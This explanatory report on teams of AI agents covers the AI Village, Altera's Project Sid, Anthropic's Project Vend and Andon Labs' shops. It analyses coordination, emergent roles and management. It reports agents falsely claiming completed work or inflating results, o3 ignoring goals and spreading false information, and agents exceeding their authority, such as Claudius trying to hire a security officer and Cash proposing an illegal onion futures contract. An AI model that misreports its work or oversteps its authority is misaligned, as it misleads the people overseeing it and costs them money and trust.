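In process inflation, a group keeps adding plans, rules and documents that each make sense, until it loses track of its aim. The Village's clearest example dates from August 2025, when the staff gave the agents a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. Kozobarich describes how Opus 4 suggested a worldwide artwork visible from a satellite, which Gemini 2.5 Pro scaled down to a scavenger hunt. The other agents praised each new idea and added their own,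 including buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule across 24 time zones. o3 started on a flowchart for the data, and within five minutes the scavenger hunt had become the "Global Data Mosaic".

Each addition followed from the one before. A hunt needs locations, locations produce data, and data seems to need a dashboard. But every part has to work. If each part has a 90% chance of working, a project with three parts has a 73% chance of success, and one with twelve has a 28% chance. Adding the twelfth part lowers the chance only from 31% to 28%, so the agent that proposes it sees little harm. These figures are invented, but the real project failed at one of its simplest parts. AI Digest records that the agents lost two full days because o3 had made a Google form that nobody else could open. A human eventually found the right link.

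Better models alone may not fix this. Kozobarich also describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents were to write a constitution and then use it to make policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy. They warned one another against getting bogged down in process but kept debating it. They had an incentive to produce policy, so indifference to the goal doesn't fully explain their behavior.

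Imitation may be part of it. In *The AI Village*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Binksmith recalled that the agents kept writing Google documents for one another when they could have typed the same text into the chat. He thought they were imitating human professionals. When he pointed out the waste, the agents banned Google documents and switched to files on their own computers, which the other agents could not open.

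The structure of the group probably contributes too. In the chat, adding an idea is easy and usually earns praise, but no agent has the job of removing ideas. At the June 2026 event, Schiavo took on that job when she asked the agents to remove duplication from their planning files, and they promptly cut the files down to one main document. It seems the agents could simplify their work when asked but had not seen the need themselves.

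### False completion

Agents can also stop too early. In false completion, they treat a convenient sign as proof that the work is done before they have met the goal. For example, when o3 tested the website for the screener, an automatic check may have confirmed only that the server responded, not that the page contained the right document. In the summer of 2025, Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 tests of its own abilities, but Tekofsky found that it had done only a fraction of them.

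Kozobarich observes that once one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others tend to do the same. The Village's design makes this easy, because every agent's prompt includes recent chat messages, while evidence that the work is unfinished may be in a file that none of them has opened. When five agents sign off together, they may not have made five independent judgements, because four of them may have relied only on the first agent's message.

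Newer agents have not entirely lost this habit. In June 2026, the agents in #rest had the goal of beating as many games as they could, and several began counting solved arithmetic problems as games. Sonnet 4.6 had claimed more than two million of these completions before the staff objected. The agents then changed their approach and had finished sixteen distinct games by the end of the week. In October 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 spent nearly seven hours waiting for a confirmation email and then declared its goal "fully achieved", arguing that the process was itself the proof.

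Some agents now check one another's work far more seriously. Claude Opus 5 spent most of the second half of 2026 disproving mathematical conjectures, and other agents regularly ran its programs to confirm the results. AI Digest reports that four agents once ran the same program without finding a fault, but two others read the code and found two defects, one of them a condition that held in only one direction. Rerunning a program repeats any errors in its logic. Opus 5 came to that conclusion itself and stopped describing such reruns as independent verification.

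However, agents can judge their work accurately and still fail to improve it. During the week on global suffering, the staff told the agents to check every hour whether their approach was working. All the agents in #best admitted that they were reaching almost nobody, but they never found a way to change that.

### Coordination gain

None of these cases shows by itself whether a group was worth having. For that, one needs the coordination gain, which is the group's result minus the best single agent's result under the same goal and budget:

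G = V(group) − max V(single agent)

V is a measure of success that suits the goal, such as money raised or attendance. If a group raises $500 and the best single agent raises $400, the gain is $100. The gain is negative if the agents interfere with one another.

The 2025 study ran six agents for 36 hours, or 216 agent-hours in total. A single agent used for comparison could get 36 hours, to match the group's schedule, or 216, to match its total effort. If it does as well in 36 hours, the group used six times the effort without doing better. If it needs all 216, the group at least finished sooner.

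Picking the best single agent after the fact also makes the group look worse than it is. Suppose four agents are equally able, but luck spreads their scores along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each agent runs once, the best score will be about 10 points above the average. A group that scores exactly the average would then seem to have a coordination gain of about −10. Repeating the runs or choosing the single agent in advance would avoid this.

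AI Digest has tried single agents on some of the Village's goals. Tekofsky writes that they were typically "similarly effective to the whole village", which suggests that working as a group added almost nothing. But she mentions only "a few experiments", without giving their number, the goals and models, the hours each agent had, or how anyone judged effectiveness. The remark is informative because it comes from people who watched the group every day and had no obvious reason to play down its achievements. It cannot support a precise estimate, though, and it dates from the beginning of 2026, before the better-organised work of that summer.

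The three cases from 2025 are broadly consistent with it. Opus 4.1 produced a working screener alone while several others struggled with the joint website, although it may have drawn on their research. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7 would probably have lost little if the other four agents had not taken part in the study. The event looks more like a team effort, since three agents supplied the story, the publicity and the live correction, but nobody knows whether Sonnet could have done all of it alone.

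In May 2026, the agents in #rest ran their own comparison of ways to review code. AI Digest describes three conditions: a single agent, a pair that could organise itself freely, and a fixed chain in which a proposer, a sceptic, a synthesizer and a verifier took turns. The first tasks were so easy that every condition scored 525 out of 550. In a harder test, the proposer posted its guesses in the public chat, where the competing pair could read them. In a later session, the chain did 12.5% worse than the single agent because the synthesizer lost information when it combined the reviews. The agents then removed the synthesizer, but the gap stayed about the same, this time because the proposer accepted factual errors from the sceptic. The percentage means little because the design was so improvised and the result has no reported margin of error, but both ways of losing accuracy are plausible.

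A Google DeepMind preprint posted in late 2025 similarly suggests that a team of agents often does worse than one agent alone, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford, also says that current agents do not work well as a team in many settings.

Agents can also do better in a group than alone. When the Village agents competed to complete computer games, they announced which games they were beating, and others switched to those games. According to Tekofsky, the agents that copied scored higher than they would have alone. When AI Digest repeated the goal without a shared chat, the agents stuck with whichever game they had found first. The information took almost no effort to share, and each agent could use it without waiting for the others.

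In the 2026 runs, the most promising benefit of working as a group was that agents could check each other's work. GPT-5.5 caught the invented scores in the research project, and Opus 4.8 caught the false translations before they could mislead anyone in an emergency. On the last day of the individual goals, GPT-6.1 Terra took two minutes to find a gap in one of Opus 5's overnight calculations. But a single agent might catch many of the same errors if it reviewed its work in a new session, without the assumptions that produced them. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same total budget as the group and let it use part of that budget for such reviews.

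## Roles that agents take up by themselves

A group of agents could outperform its best member if the agents divided the work and each kept to its own part. Designers can assign these roles, but agents might also take them up by themselves. The best-known evidence that agents do this comes from Project Sid, in which Altera reported that identical agents in a Minecraft village became farmers, miners, guards and blacksmiths within minutes.

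### One decision for speech and action

Altera's agents ran on an architecture called PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration). PIANO runs ten modules at once, whereas a Village agent takes one action and waits for the result. The modules include memory, goal generation, social awareness, talking and skill execution, which carries out actions in the game. Each module reads from and writes to a shared record of the agent's state at its own speed. Small, fast networks handle reflexes while slower modules work on goals, so an agent can react to a threat before it finishes planning.

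Modules that run separately can contradict each other. *Project Sid* gives the example of Bob, who asks Abby for a pickaxe. Abby's talking module answers "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off to explore, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. PIANO addresses this with a central module called the cognitive controller. It receives selected parts of the agent's state, makes one high-level decision and broadcasts it to the other modules, so the same decision shapes what the agent says and does. A single model call could also produce speech and action together, but Altera expected this to fail once an agent had to control its gaze, face and limbs as well.

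The designers decide what reaches the controller, so they could make agents very sociable by always letting social information through. Altera measured the effect of the social modules, which supply this information, in a world of 50 agents. It compared how likeable each agent should be, given its assigned traits, with how likeable the others found it. For each extra point of likeability, the others' rating rose by 0.37 points with the social modules and 0.16 without them. In a smaller test, a chef with little food to give away favoured the characters that seemed to value him most.

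The agents were also fairly competent on their own. When Altera placed 25 of them too far apart to meet, each collected an average of 17 different items in half an hour, although some that started in poor locations found fewer than five. In the four-hour run, 49 agents together found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items and then stopped making progress.

### Thirty agents in a village

To study roles, Altera ran three simulations per condition, each with 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes. Every agent had the same personality and community goal, which was to survive and create an efficient village. Each knew the locations of a pasture, a forest, an ore cave, farmland and the town hall. Every five to ten seconds, an agent generated a "social goal", such as securing the village's food supply by farming. After the run, Altera used GPT-4o to infer roles from each agent's goals, in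 sets of five.

The agents took up a variety of roles, mostly kept them, and acted in line with them. Farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, artists picked flowers, and guards crafted fences. When Altera removed the social-awareness module, which let agents form profiles of one another, their roles became more alike and did not last.

In two further conditions, Altera changed only the community goal. Villages told to create a military society had scouts and strategists, while those told to create an artistic one had curators and collectors. These roles did not appear in the other kinds of village. This shows that the agents adapted their stated aims to the group's goal. However, GPT-4o named the roles from those stated aims, so a goal worded in military terms was likely to produce military job titles.

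The prompt that generated the social goals also explains some of the main result. It listed what the other agents were doing and told the agent to keep its current subgoal unless it had none or had already accomplished it. A goal like "ensure a stable food supply" is never fully accomplished, so an agent that started farming was instructed to continue. The shared personality included a preference for working alone, which may have pushed agents toward separate jobs. The prompt also forbade agents to become builders, but builders still appear among the roles that GPT-4o inferred.

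The instruction to keep a subgoal probably doesn't fully explain why the roles were stable. If the agents without social awareness also received it, it wasn't enough to keep their roles stable. Knowing what the others were doing seems to have mattered. But Altera measured roles and actions, not whether the villages with more roles produced more food or survived better. It also acknowledged that models trained on human writing cannot show how social institutions arise from nothing, and GPT-4o's training data presumably included many descriptions of villages with farmers and blacksmiths.

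### Diversity and persistence

Altera measured the variety of roles with entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of agents in a role, and the sum runs over all roles. H is low when most agents have the same role, and zero when all of them do. If 30 agents divide equally among six roles, each p is 1/6 and H is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. If 24 agents are farmers and six are miners, H is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72 bits.

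High entropy doesn't show that agents took account of one another. If 30 agents each picked one of six roles by rolling a die, the expected entropy would be about 2.46 bits, almost as high as for a perfectly even split. Entropy also depends on how finely the observer distinguishes roles. If half the agents are farmers and half are miners, entropy is 1 bit. If the observer then relabels half of the farmers as engineers, it rises to 1.5 bits, although no agent has changed jobs. Altera faced this ambiguity with an agent labelled an engineer, which spent its time on advanced farming and could equally have counted as a farmer.

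Entropy also doesn't measure whether roles last. If the six groups of five swapped jobs every minute, H would stay at 2.58 bits, but there would be no lasting division of labour. Researchers can measure persistence by counting the agents that have the same role at two different times and comparing the result with chance. In a village with 24 farmers and six miners, reshuffling the jobs at random would leave about 68% of agents in the same role (0.8² + 0.2²), compared with about 17% in a village with six equal roles. A persistence of 70% would therefore be close to chance in the first village but far above it in the second.

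Altera's rolling sets of five goals can make roles look steadier than they are. If the set moves forward one goal at a time, it shares four goals with the previous set. Each set also covers less than a minute of play. A stricter test would compare an agent's role in, say, the fifth and fifteenth minutes.

Agents can take on many different roles without keeping them. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) reports an experiment with about 25,000 task runs. When agents could choose their own roles for each task, groups of eight invented 5,006 different role names, though many of these may describe much the same work. An index of role stability fell to nearly zero. In other runs, agents built up skill profiles and the system matched them to subtasks by competence. The index was then 0.75 in groups of four and 0.91 in groups of 64. The contrast suggests that agents need some record of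 their past work for their roles to last. In Altera's village, the carried-over subgoal may have served as that record.

### Taxes and a religion

Altera also tested whether agents would follow a collective rule and change it. Each world had 25 taxpayers, three influencers and an election manager. The taxpayers already had occupations, so this experiment does not show how roles form. A constitution required them to deposit 20% of their inventory in a community chest. Every two minutes, they received a signal and had 20 seconds to make the deposit. Partway through, the agents commented on the constitution, the election manager turned the comments into amendments, and the taxpayers voted. The new constitution took effect after ten minutes, and five more rounds of tax followed.

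Before the vote, taxpayers deposited about 20%, whichever side the influencers were on. Afterwards, they paid more in worlds with pro-tax influencers and less in worlds with anti-tax ones. In one anti-tax run, the amendments cut the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Altera ran four simulations of each condition, as well as a control in which the influencers campaigned but the constitution stayed frozen. Payments hardly changed in the control, so the influencers evidently affected payments by getting the rule changed, not by argument alone.

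Agents paid the tax without police to enforce it. They may have been cooperating voluntarily or just following an instruction, since they had read the rule and then received a signal to pay. To tell the difference, an experimenter would have to make the items valuable enough that agents were tempted to keep them.

The experiment on religion was a single run with 500 agents spread over six towns and the countryside. Twenty of them, all in Meadowbrook, were priests of Pastafarianism, the parody religion of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and had personalities that drove them to seek converts. Altera counted an agent as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both groups were still growing after two hours, and converts carried the words to other towns.

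By this definition, an agent that said "I'm not interested in the Spaghetti Monster" would be a direct convert. Agents could move from unconverted to indirect to direct but never back, so the number of converts could not fall. The run shows that a phrase can spread through a large population of agents when 20 of them keep repeating it, but not how many agents took up the religion in any stronger sense, such as by seeking converts themselves. Altera also tracked topics that agents came up with on their own, and these differed by town. Agents in Woodhaven talked about ecology, while pranks were popular in Clearwater. A single run can't show whether the towns would differ in the same way again.

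### Later experiments

These results date from 2024, and GPT-4o is now far behind the leading models. The closest later experiment in Minecraft had four agents and a different goal, so it is not a replication. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a single run in which the agents had to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The instructions left the agents to decide how to share the work. Ten minutes in, an agent called janesick proposed a division of labour, and within a minute another, auratian, replied with a different plan. The agents soon settled on jobs. One looked for food, beds and flint, one mined diamonds, janesick made iron tools, and auratian prepared the portal to the next part of the game. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

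All four agents used the same model, so differences between models cannot explain who did what. Faldor and colleagues conclude that each agent settled into a role, but the agents' jobs changed a good deal as the game went on. The agent that began by collecting food later destroyed six of the ten crystals that kept healing the dragon. Janesick went from making tools to finding a fortress and calculating the location of the stronghold. The agents seem to have divided the work again at each stage rather than keeping fixed roles, which may be more useful in a game whose tasks keep changing.

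Agents developed lasting specialties in a simulation with more repetition. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 18 agents divided their labour among three resources over 30 rounds, with no central authority assigning the work. Each condition was run five times. A score for how fixed the division of labour had become reached 0.972 when agents had balanced skills and rose faster, to 0.985, when different groups were good at different things. Twelve of the agents belonged to two family clans, and all had an elaborate model of emotion and social identity, so the result may not apply to simpler agents. The task also stayed the same, which gave the agents little reason to change jobs.

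Without assigned roles, agents can also all do the same thing. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed the role descriptions from teams working on hard mathematics problems. For each of the three models tested, the share of cases in which every agent in a team asserted its own final answer in the first cycle was at most 12% with roles and at least 84.6% without them. The prompt without roles included a request for every agent's current best answer, which encouraged this. The task also matters, because any agent can try to solve a mathematics problem by itself, whereas a village needs food, wood and iron at the same time.

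Agents can divide work more easily when they can see what the others are doing. In Dochkina's experiment, agents that chose their roles simultaneously, with only a record of roles from earlier tasks, often duplicated one another. When they chose in turn, and each could read the finished work of those before it, they filled the gaps, and the judged quality of their solutions was 44% higher. This fits Altera's finding that roles became more uniform when agents could not form profiles of their neighbours.

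*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a harder case, in which agents cannot communicate. Each agent in a group proposes a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total is too high or too low. If the total is 20 too low and ten identical agents each add 5, it overshoots by 30 and can then swing above and below the target for many rounds. Human groups solve this game by developing complementary roles.

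Agents with identical plain instructions showed little coordinated alignment. When Riedl gave each agent a different persona, stable individual differences appeared. Tests that shuffled the agents' identities helped confirm that these differences belonged to particular agents. But the differences complemented each other in a way that served the group's goal only when the prompt also told agents to think about what the others might do. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), groups did better only when they had both alignment on the goal and complementary behaviour.

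### Habits that lasted for months

Stable characters were easy to find in the AI Village. Tekofsky's September 2025 post *The Persona-lities of the AI Village* describes how o3 ignored prompts to work on the group's goals and spent weeks on a "master spreadsheet" that reached 856 rows. The Claude models kept working on whatever the goal was, though Claude Opus 4 sometimes reported results at least twice as good as the real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro started out making art and kept making it through many later goals that had little to do with art. It also tried an unusually wide range of tools and produced the Village's first podcast. Tekofsky suspects that it explored so much because it kept failing to click the right buttons.

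At one point, o3 was formatting spreadsheets, Gemini was designing an art exhibition, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was writing a document about a game, and Opus 4 was programming an application to analyse communication. Four agents with four different activities have an entropy of 2 bits, the highest possible for a group of four. This alone doesn't show that the Village had specialised, because a task that only one agent is doing, such as formatting a spreadsheet for weeks, does not necessarily contribute anything.

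Models in the same family sometimes shared habits. When GPT-5 arrived, it began its first goal by creating a spreadsheet, while o3 was still working on its own. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky says that both models were notorious for neglecting goals in favour of spreadsheets for weeks at a time. This was more plausibly a shared tendency of OpenAI's models at the time than a division of labour, because an agent filling a gap would have chosen something o3 wasn't already doing. GPT-5.2, however, did not have the same problem.

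Memory could strengthen a tendency that was weak at first, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes strengthened its belief in bugs. An agent that has written about its spreadsheet 30 times has 30 reminders to keep working on it, while a human's correction adds only one line, as Tekofsky points out about Gemini. Praise from other agents also reinforces habits.

Tekofsky acknowledges that the Village normally had one instance of each model, with one set of notes. A second Gemini 2.5 Pro with an empty memory might have become an artist too, or spent the year on something else. The resemblance between o3 and GPT-5 is useful evidence because they had separate memories, but they shared a chat and may have copied each other.

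Agents may not keep to a written persona. *MoltNet* (2026) followed about 148,000 agents for a month on MoltBook, a social network for AI agents. Their behaviour matched their declared personas only weakly, and the match got worse as they interacted more. Agents posted more often and drifted further from their personas after a post received many upvotes. The habits of the Village's agents lasted much longer, perhaps because they came from the models' training and the agents' own notes rather than from a description they had to follow.

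### Swapping and removing agents

Swapping models between roles could show what sustains a habit. For example, the staff could rerun the Village from the same starting point with o3 and a Claude model in each other's places, each using the other's notes. If the Claude model took over the spreadsheets, the cause would be the notes or the needs of the group. If o3 started a new spreadsheet in its new place, the cause would be the model. Repeating the swap with empty notes would separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the group. Each version would need several runs, since an agent might start a spreadsheet by chance.

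Such a swap would change nothing in Project Sid's experiment on roles, because all 30 agents already had the same model and personality. A better test would be to remove the farmers halfway through. If other agents then switched to farming more often than in an undisturbed village, they would be responding to the need for farmers. If none switched, the original farmers probably just happened to start farming and kept going.

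The Village staff removed o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months. But its removal was a poor test of this kind, because newer models joined around the same time. Removing an agent is also informative only if the others need its work, and the group didn't need o3's spreadsheets.

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) came closer to a controlled test of how agents respond to an absent participant. Several different models discussed a project, such as planning a food delivery app, without assigned roles. One participant was a discontinued model that returned only error notices. In the basic version, the others reacted to its failure in only 6 of 21 runs. Of the 13 reactions, eight merely noted its absence, two took over its tasks, and three redistributed them. El Kandoussi describes this as a degree of built-in fault tolerance, but because the failed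 agent had never done any work, the test doesn't show whether agents would replace a colleague who had been doing a particular job.

Dochkina removed working agents at random from groups of 32 and, in a separate test, replaced the models behind a quarter of the agents. Both times, the quality of the group's work recovered within one iteration. This is more encouraging, but it doesn't show whether another agent took over the missing role. With 31 agents left, the group may have had enough spare capacity to work well without anyone in that role.

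El Kandoussi's study also gives some evidence that visible roles reflect differences between models. It scored each agent's behaviour, such as leading, agreeing or making small talk, and compared the resulting profiles. On a scale where 1 means that two agents had the same mix of behaviours, similarity averaged 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of copies of one model. These behaviours almost vanished when each agent worked alone, as expected, because it had nobody to lead or agree with. But technical contributions also dropped, from 39% of messages to 4%. So a model can have a tendency that appears only when it works with other agents.

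Testing agents alone is a better way to check whether they depend on each other. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) did this with pairs of agents that had learned to prepare and deliver food in the game Overcooked. In a kitchen where each agent could reach everything, both still made deliveries when they worked alone, so the team's good score had not required cooperation. In a kitchen that forced them to rely on each other, neither could deliver anything alone.

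The same work shows that a division of labour can consist of the agents' own tendencies. In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. After training without role labels, three of seven agents collected between 57 and 60 apples each, three cleaned and collected none, and one hardly moved. Each agent had its own trained component, so its role was built into it. Replacing a cleaner with a copy of an apple collector would probably leave the river dirtier and the group with fewer apples. The Village's models, by contrast, came from competing companies that had not trained them to work as a team, and o3's training did not adjust its preference for spreadsheets to what Claude or Gemini left undone.

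## Roles and managers that designers assign

In the AI Village, o3 spent weeks on spreadsheets without being told to, and the village had no reliable way to produce the roles its goals required. Designers can instead assign roles by writing a job into each agent's prompt, giving the agent the tools for that job and deciding which agent reports to which. Anthropic did this in its office shop after a single agent had lost money there.

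### One shopkeeper

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed the shop alone. Anthropic told it in the prompt that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to make a profit, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual goods. But when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It also quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, without checking what they cost. The shop's steepest loss came from buying a large batch of metal cubes and selling them for less than Claudius had paid.

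Claudius gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up about 99% of its customers. For example, if an item cost Claudius $4 and it set the price at $5, the discount would cut the price to $3.75, a loss of 25 cents per sale. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes. Anthropic reports that it was offering them again within days.

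Claudius ran on a model trained to be helpful, and it tended to give in to whoever was asking. A manager seems an obvious remedy, because a manager that never deals with customers is not under the same pressure.

### A manager and a merchandise agent

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had a database of customers and orders, an inventory system that always showed what it had paid for each item, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. It could also send payment links, so customers paid before it ordered anything.

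Anthropic added two more agents. Seymour Cash, the "CEO", gave Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to Seymour Cash in a Slack channel for agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom T-shirts, hats and other merchandise so that Claudius could focus on food and drinks.

Cash gave inconsistent revenue figures in one message. It set a third-quarter target of $15,000, reported a total so far of $2,649.20 and put the remaining gap at $12,287.25. With that total, the gap should have been $12,350.80, which is $63.55 more. Cash may have combined figures from two different times, since its gap would fit a total of $2,712.75.

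The target was a bigger problem than the arithmetic. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's seven office vending machines had together sold just over $14,000 of goods by late August. Cash was asking one business to sell about that much in three months.

### What the manager changed

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently and approved about eight times as many.

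Whether this saved money depends on how common each concession was at the start, and Anthropic gives only the relative changes. For example, if the shop had gone from 100 discounts worth $2 each and 20 refunds worth $10 each to 20 discounts and 60 refunds, the total cost would have risen from $400 to $640. If it had started with only five refunds and ended with 15, the total would have fallen from $250 to $190. The shop was also selling more and opening new locations, so part of the rise in refunds may reflect more sales. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of its CEO.

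Claudius seems to have accepted the CEO's authority. Andon Labs describes a deployment, probably the same one, in which a CEO agent supervised two agents that ran daily operations. Over several months, Andon Labs saw no case of either agent trying to overrule or sidestep the CEO. This is weak evidence of obedience, because an agent that gets its way eight times out of nine has little reason to rebel. Claudius also didn't always ask the CEO first. After a report of shoplifting, it began negotiating with an employee to act as its security officer for $10 an hour. Another employee objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, and only then did it mention that the hire would need the CEO's approval.

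### Why Cash missed what Claudius missed

Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model. The danger in this is easiest to see with a little probability. Let q be the chance that an agent overlooks the flaw in a bad deal, and suppose that its manager has the same error rate. The symbol ρ (rho) is the correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always overlook the same flaws. The chance that both miss a flaw is then:

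P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each agent misses 30% of bad deals and their errors are independent, 9% of bad deals get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, almost 26% do. If the correlation is 1, all 30% do, and the manager catches nothing that its subordinate missed. These numbers are illustrative, and the real correlation was below 1, since Cash had different instructions and did refuse some requests. But Anthropic observed that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

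In one case, a product engineer asked whether the shop would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant and proposed a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if it was lower, the engineer would pay the shop. Neither agent noticed that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told them about the law.

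The contract was also poor business. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, the shop would have owed $140, and it charged nothing for taking that risk, even though Cash had banned pricing below a 50% margin. The second agent approved the contract enthusiastically but added no facts about onions, contracts or the law.

Cash faced pressure from Claudius rather than from customers. A model trained to be helpful may accommodate a subordinate who asks for a favour as readily as a customer who asks for a discount. This would explain why Cash approved so many requests, although Anthropic did not test that explanation separately.

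The agents also distracted each other. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Cash and Claudius had been chatting all night. In one message, headed "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE", Cash celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes in which the business had supposedly gone from nothing to $527 and an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents". Claudius repeated the heading and added a list of "ultimate completion metrics".

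Each message in such an exchange becomes part of the other agent's next prompt and makes an equally excited reply more likely. At night, no customer was there to change the subject by asking for a drink. Two copies of one model also have the same habits, so neither is likely to steer the conversation back to practical matters. Anthropic notes that this resembles the "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had already described in Claude 4 models.

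Andon Labs found that its agents were consistently wordier and less professional with one another than with customers. It also found that a single agent could spiral on its own. When the company's staff were slow to handle some refunds, a CEO agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote in its reasoning of a "nuclear payment" apocalypse and created many useless notes and tasks. A manager running on another developer's model might therefore interrupt some of these spirals, but it could also start one itself. Anthropic eventually stopped most of Cash's nightly rambling with firmer prompts.

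### Checks and separate duties

Anthropic gives more credit to requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery times before replying to a customer's request for a new product. Its prices went up and its promised delivery times grew longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic described this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters".

Unlike a manager's approval, a required check gives the agent new information. If Claudius asks Cash whether $20 is a good price for a metal cube, it gets another opinion from the same model. If it looks up the supplier's price and finds that the cube costs $35, it has a fact that neither agent had before. A required check also applies to every order, whereas an agent that chooses when to check will skip the orders that look fine to it, including those it is wrong about.

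Anthropic also considers Clothius a more successful addition than Cash, and thinks this is partly because Clothius's duties were clearly separate from Claudius's. Claudius no longer had to switch between restocking drinks and designing hats, and neither agent needed the other's permission to work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* cites Anthropic's charts showing that the branded stress ball, the most popular custom product, had a profit margin of over 40%. Hats with the shop's own name sold at a 50% loss, so specialisation did not prevent every pricing mistake.

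It is hard to say how much of Clothius's success came from the division of labour. Merchandise may be more profitable than snacks, whichever agent sells it. Tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave them itself, a change unrelated to how the agents were organised. To isolate the effect of a separate role, Anthropic would have had to let Claudius sell the same merchandise alone, with the same design tools.

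### Why the profits do not settle it

The weekly figures that The Decoder describes show heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. At the end of August, Andon Labs said that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. If its three-agent hierarchy was the one in Anthropic's shop, the manager agent had been running for months before profits became steady. In that case, supervision alone was not enough to produce steady profits, though it could have contributed.

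Several other things changed during those months. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, shortly before the steady profits began. It also kept revising the prompts and tools, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which may partly explain why the shop lost less money. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases were not completely separate.

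Models, tools, prompts, locations and customers could each be old or new, which makes 32 possible combinations, and the profit chart shows only one sequence of them. The chart therefore can't be used to separate the effects of the checks, the division of duties, the manager and the better model. Anthropic's preference for procedures is a judgement by people who read the logs. It is plausible because they could see individual orders go better when Claudius checked the price first, but it is not a measured effect.

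Anthropic could have used the extra machines to test whether a manager helped, by having Cash supervise only some of them and swapping the two groups after a month. It could then have compared shops that used the same model in the same weeks. Even four machines would have been a small sample, but the comparison would have been better evidence about the effect of a manager than the rise in combined profits is.

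### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since used similar structures in larger businesses. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent acts as chief executive of each business, and sub-agents handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. Humans do the physical work.

In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop and told it to make a profit while spending less than $100,000. SFist (2026) reports that Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. Luna later forecast a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. According to Moneywise, the company's staff still approved significant purchases, so Luna was not fully in charge.

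More detailed figures are available for the café that the company opened in Stockholm in April 2026, whose agent, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,700, in the first two weeks. By early May, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. That budget had been more than $21,000, and UNB's *AI agent runs experimental Stockholm café as experts raise concerns* adds that much of the spending went on setting up. A new café normally spends heavily before it earns much, so these figures are not enough to judge whether this one was succeeding.

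According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A required check of the café's equipment might have prevented the egg order, but here the baristas did the checking after the goods had arrived.

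None of this shows whether a lead agent with subordinates does better than an agent working alone, because Andon Labs has no comparable shop or café run by a single agent.

### Coding teams that tried several structures

Software projects are better than shops for comparing ways of organising agents, because a program's tests show within minutes whether a change works, while a shop may need months to show a profit. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, tried several ways of organising agents around the beginning of 2026. Its main project was building a web browser from scratch.

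Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes agents that started with no hierarchy and used a shared file to see what the others were doing and to claim tasks. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that other agents couldn't change it at the same time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and twenty of them got through only as much work as two or three.

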